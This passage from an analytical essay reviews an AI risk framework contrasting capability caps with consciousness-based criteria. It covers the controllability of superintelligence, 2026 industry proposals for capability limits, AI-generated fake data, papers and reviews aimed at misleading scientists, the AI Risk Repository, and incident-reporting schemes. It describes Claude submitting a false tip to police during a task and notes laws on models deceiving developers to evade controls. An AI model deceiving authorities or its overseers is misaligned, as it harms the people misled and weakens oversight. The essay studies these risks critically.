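A supporter of AS can reply that people could not control a superintelligence, whoever built it. That is a reason to want a cap, but it leaves open how to enforce one. Imperfect enforcement is often good enough, as with laws against fraud, and building the most capable AI takes large amounts of hardware that governments could monitor. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could do irreversible damage, a cap that almost everyone respected might still fail.

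EC's supporters respond to superintelligence differently. They follow Deutsch in thinking that such a system would differ from humans only in speed and memory, and that technology could give humans more of both. Even if they are right in principle, timing is a problem. AI took months to pass the best human Go players, and the paper gives no estimate of how long enhancing people would take. Malicious people could also enhance themselves.

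Yampolskiy's later work is closer to AS, but less optimistic about engineering. In the 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, Yampolskiy finds no evidence that people could safely control superintelligence and argues that nobody should build it without proof that such control is possible. This position fits the 2018 admission that AS offers no route to a safe superintelligence, but is much harder to reconcile with EC, whose supporters consider superintelligence of no special interest.

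### Whether unpredictable means uncontrollable

The case for EC moves from the claim that nobody can predict a Type II system's ideas to the claim that nobody can control the system. The second claim does not follow from the first, because people can control what someone is able to do without knowing what that person will think. For example, a prison can usually hold a prisoner even though the governor cannot predict what the prisoner will think of next.

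One of the prisoner's new ideas may be a way to escape. The chance of this depends on how capable the prisoner is compared with the prison's designers. For an AI, capability here means its level of intelligence, which EC sets aside and AS puts first. EC therefore has to take some account of intelligence to determine when a Type II system would really be beyond control.

Part of the disagreement may be verbal. Aliman and colleagues say that people could not control Type II AI with the methods they can try on Type I AI, such as giving it ethical goals. This leaves open other means of control, such as laws or locked doors. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* also describes human creativity as partly guided by experience and the task at hand, so an observer could predict something about a Type II system's ideas, if not their exact content. Aliman and colleagues also insist that a Type II AI need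 not be more dangerous than a Type I AI, especially one that a malicious person has designed.

### Recognising a Type II system

Regulators who adopted EC would need to know which type of AI they were dealing with, but no accepted test for consciousness in AI exists. Aliman and colleagues suggest that a system able to ask "what if" questions about itself and others would not merely be imitating a conscious being. They take this idea from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who argues that a being without consciousness couldn't even formulate the puzzle of why it is conscious. But a language model can write fluently about that puzzle because it has learned from people who did. A regulator would need evidence beyond what the system writes, and the researchers don't explain what that evidence would be.

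Suppose, for example, that an AI proves a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for more than a century. The proof is new knowledge, and experts may learn from it why the conjecture is true. If a human had found the proof alone, nobody would doubt that a Type II system had produced it.

A computer can check that every step of the AI's proof is correct, but this does not show whether the AI consciously understood any of them. People who disagree about whether the AI is Type I can therefore all accept the proof without changing their minds. The verdict is clearer for AS, because success where generations of mathematicians had failed is strong evidence of superhuman ability on that task.

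If regulators mistook a Type II system for Type I, they would permit what counts as slavery under EC. The opposite mistake would give human rights to a machine, and regulators might give up control over it for no good reason.

### The capability limits proposed in 2026

Some leaders of AI companies now support limits too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits for the whole industry in November 2026, with perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and more capable models usually score lower. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*th word or part of a word that actually came next, its average loss over *N* of them is *L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*, and its perplexity is e^*L*. A perplexity of eight means the model's uncertainty is, on average,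 equal to that of a choice between eight equally likely options.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would need safeguards in place before each step up. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes their argument that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This separates alignment from control, as the AI safety paradox does, but they attribute the loss of control to a gap in understanding between humans and AI, which is much closer to the reasoning behind AS.

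Altman and Brockman's proposal resembles AS only in that both limit AI. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would stop AI at the level of an average person, whereas Altman and Brockman would let it go further and raise the limit as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. Tying the limit to human capabilities has more in common with EC. They also propose a shared rule about when to proceed, but nothing like the built-in delays and biases of AS. These similarities are not evidence that OpenAI drew on either strategy.

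Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A laboratory could therefore make a model better at science or programming without changing its loss.

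AS has the same weakness. Trazzi and Yampolskiy noticed that a cap on operations per second would fail if an AI used a more efficient algorithm than the brain, just as a cap on loss would fail if a laboratory improved its AI in other ways. They responded by limiting many resources at once and trying to forbid self-improvement altogether. Kaplan aims more narrowly to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly building better AI) without human oversight.

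## Citations and use of the framework since 2021

Two of the framework's three authors have been its main users since 2021. Nobody outside the original group appears to have published an application or sustained critique of either retrospective analysis, or a study of the contrast between AS and EC. It therefore seems untested whether a second team would get similar clusters or discard the same events. The lack of published critiques doesn't mean that other researchers accept the method.

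Aliman and Kester later wrote about deepfakes and AI-aided deception. They kept the design fictions but dropped most of the procedure that led up to them.

### Deepfake attacks on science

Before the observatory, their 2020 paper *Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses* had proposed using immersive design fictions to invent defences, with deepfakes in virtual reality journalism as its example. In August 2021, *Epistemic defenses against scientific and empirical adversarial AI attacks* introduced the term "SEA AI attacks" for deliberate attempts to mislead scientists or engineers with AI-generated material. Such attacks were technically feasible but not yet common.

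Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Immoral programming*, describe three ways to carry one out.

- **Fake data.** They cite an experiment in which researchers trained the language model GPT-2 to write false reports of cyber threats. Defence systems that learn from such reports could absorb the errors, and cybersecurity experts labelled most of the fakes as true.
- **Fake articles.** An attacker could publish a flood of papers confirming that some security method works, so that its users lower their guard.
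- **Fake reviews.** In a small study, reviews written by a version of GPT-2 misled experienced reviewers.

Automated disconcertion, the doubt that deepfakes create merely by existing, also applies to peer review. Reviewers who know that AI can write papers can dismiss a genuine one as probably artificial.

Aliman and Kester also tried the attack themselves. They gave GPT-2 and a larger model, GPT-J, two sentences from their own abstract 20 times each and picked out fragments to illustrate the results. GPT-2's output included a made-up article on deepfaked Cambridge theses, attributed to a physics journal. They say the output was often inconsistent. A hand-picked sample also can't show how often a model would produce something convincing.

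### From worse pasts to better ones

For their method, Aliman and Kester refer to AI safety frameworks that recommend design fictions. They cite a 2021 work by Aliman and colleagues, which is almost certainly the observatory paper. But they changed the method considerably.

| | Observatory paper, 2021 | *Immoral programming*, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Recorded failures and misuse | Feasible attacks that were not yet common |
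| Imagined past | Mainly worse than the real one | Better than the real one |
| Selection | Only events with a plausible lethal version | No harm threshold |
| Source of ideas | Two separate groups of people | Researchers working with a language model |
| Result | Guidelines for particular clusters | Ten general defences |

In the 2022 chapter, Aliman and Kester describe a better past in which any scientist with reasonable resources could study and modify a large language model. At the time, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3. Aliman and Kester set the scenarios in the very recent past, "literally yesterday", to stress that people could already have taken many of the measures.

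The change of direction has some merit. Psychologists connect preparation mainly with imagining better outcomes (upward counterfactuals), and the 2022 version fits this finding more closely than the lethal scenarios did. The observatory paper had also suggested upward counterfactuals, but only after analysts had found a lethal scenario. Without that step, nothing ties the new scenarios to an actual event, and no rule determines which threats deserve attention.

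Three of the ten defences concern how scientists should judge claims. Scientists should value explanations above accumulated data, assess a text's content regardless of who or what wrote it, and try hard to refute their own theories. The other seven use AI and human creativity to strengthen each other. They range from ordinary practices, such as asking a language model for ideas and then criticising its answers, to more speculative ones, such as using AI to influence dreams.

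The chapter suggests that journals could rely more on registered reports, in which they judge a research proposal before the results exist, and that researchers could map where fake text might enter their work. It also proposes a training exercise in which a student and a language model each continue the same text, paragraph by paragraph, and an evaluator tries to pick out the student's version.

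The advice to ignore the source of a text is the weakest part. It works for an argument, which a reader can check step by step, but a report that hackers attacked a particular company can be plausible and still false, and checking it requires asking where it came from. Registered reports have a similar limit, because a fraudster can submit an excellent proposal and then make up the data. Mapping the entry points for fake text addresses the problem more directly.

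Aliman and Kester also assume that present-day AI can't imitate explanatory knowledge, and therefore that good explanations protect science from forgery. This was easier to believe of GPT-2 than of current AI systems, which have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Even if these systems understand nothing, a reader has to judge the explanations they produce, and some are good.

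Two later projects moved further from the observatory. *VR, Deepfakes and Epistemic Security* (2022) proposed using virtual reality to train people against deepfakes and AI to help imagine new threats. After the release of ChatGPT, Aliman and Kester designed a virtual reality game based on the psychology of stage magic in *AI-Related Misdirection Awareness In AIVR*. In the game, AI would misdirect players' perception, memory or reasoning with the techniques magicians use on an audience.

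Aliman and Kester expect AI to pass for human on the game's first level, a modern version of Turing's imitation game. On the second level, a player compares two virtual rooms and must decide which one contains a human scientist. The scientist can stand out by producing surprising new ideas on the spot. Aliman and Kester present the game as a design and report no trial with players. A trial would be worth running because it would test their claim that human creativity remains recognisable when AI imitates everything else.

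### Yampolskiy's grid in the AI Risk Repository

Yampolskiy's original eight-cell grid has been used separately from the 2021 framework, and much more visibly. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe a public database of risks mentioned in other people's frameworks, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland run. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. To sort them by cause, the team started from Yampolskiy's grid because it was simple and comprehensive, defined its categories well enough and was among the most cited taxonomies they had found, with 116 citations. These reasons concern only the older grid, so the repository is not evidence that the 2021 paper had any influence.

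Slattery and colleagues used the grid to classify a sample of risks, looked for ones that didn't fit, revised the categories and tried again. After three rounds they had a taxonomy with three factors, which they could apply to 1,480 of the risks, or 86%.

| Factor | What it records | Share of classified risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
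| Intent | Whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing | When the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The figures are rounded, and one passage gives the human share as 37%. They show what writers on AI risk discuss but don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs, since an unlikely catastrophe described in ten frameworks enters the database ten times.

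The repository's most important change was to split Yampolskiy's single list of causes into two questions, one about who acted and one about intent. An analyst can name an AI system as the entity that acted without deciding whether it is conscious, whereas Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy had removed AI as a possible cause.

This matters for the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. In the observatory's table, the tip has to be classed as somebody's mistake, made before or after deployment. An analyst using the repository's categories could record that an AI system took the action. Because Anthropic's instructions had left a gap, another might choose "other", which includes risks that arise from people and AI together. Intent is harder to settle, because Claude submitted the form to carry out its assigned task, but that task did not include misleading the police.

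The extra categories don't remove disagreement. Slattery and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, which they place in Yampolskiy's cell b, deliberate misuse after deployment. The observatory paper places AI-made disinformation under Ia, deliberate harm before deployment. Both choices are defensible, because a propagandist who builds a deepfake tool has designed harmful AI, while one who types a request into a commercial chatbot has misused somebody else's product. Now that general-purpose models can both write fake news and make deepfakes, Ib will often be the better choice, and an observatory that followed the 2021 examples would overstate how much harmful AI people build from scratch.

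The "Other" category also hides some information because it combines risks that arise both before and after deployment with risks whose timing nobody specified. The chatbot Tay, which had a poor design and abusive users, would probably fall into this category. That avoids forcing a choice, but a regulator would learn little from it about what to fix.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. A single reviewer classified each risk, with discussion where needed, and they haven't tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way. Their database also doesn't record likelihood or severity, whereas the observatory has a rough scale for harm.

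A second taxonomy in the repository sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The average framework covers only eight subdomains. AI welfare and rights, which are central to EC, appear in just two of the 74 documents.

### Near misses in incident monitoring

The repository collects risks that people have described in advance. Other organisations record events, which is closer to an observatory's work. The AI Incident Database's *Related Work* page lists several independent collections, including one by Charlie Pownall, and research that refers to the whole database, not just to single incidents. The OECD runs a monitor based on news reports, and the EU and California have written incident reporting into law.

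These schemes differ in how they treat an event that did no serious harm but could have. None of their basic definitions requires working out how much worse the event could have been.

| Scheme | What counts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Included |
| OECD monitor | Incidents, and hazards that could plausibly lead to one | Included as hazards |
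| EU AI Act (2024) | Serious incidents, such as those leading to death, serious damage to health or property, or breaches of fundamental rights law | Outside the definition |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm | Included in one case: a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |

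The OECD's concept of a hazard comes closest to a downward counterfactual, because someone has to judge whether harm could plausibly have followed. But that judgement only determines whether an event belongs in the record. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy would then have analysts look for a lethal version of the event and use it to design safety measures.

The Philadelphia tip could count as near harm or as a hazard, since the police might have acted on it. It would probably not count as a serious incident in the EU, because the police never acted. It's also unclear whether California's exception for deception would apply, since the false statement was aimed at the police and not at Anthropic. A regulator that relied only on mandatory reports could therefore miss the event, although it revealed a weakness that might matter more next time.

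If the legal duties extended to every near miss, a regulator might overlook important reports among thousands of trivial ones, because AI systems constantly make harmless mistakes. Companies would also have reason to resist a duty to describe how their products could have killed someone, because a plaintiff could later use the description in court. An independent observatory would have less to fear from writing such scenarios, but it would still need the companies to tell it what had happened.
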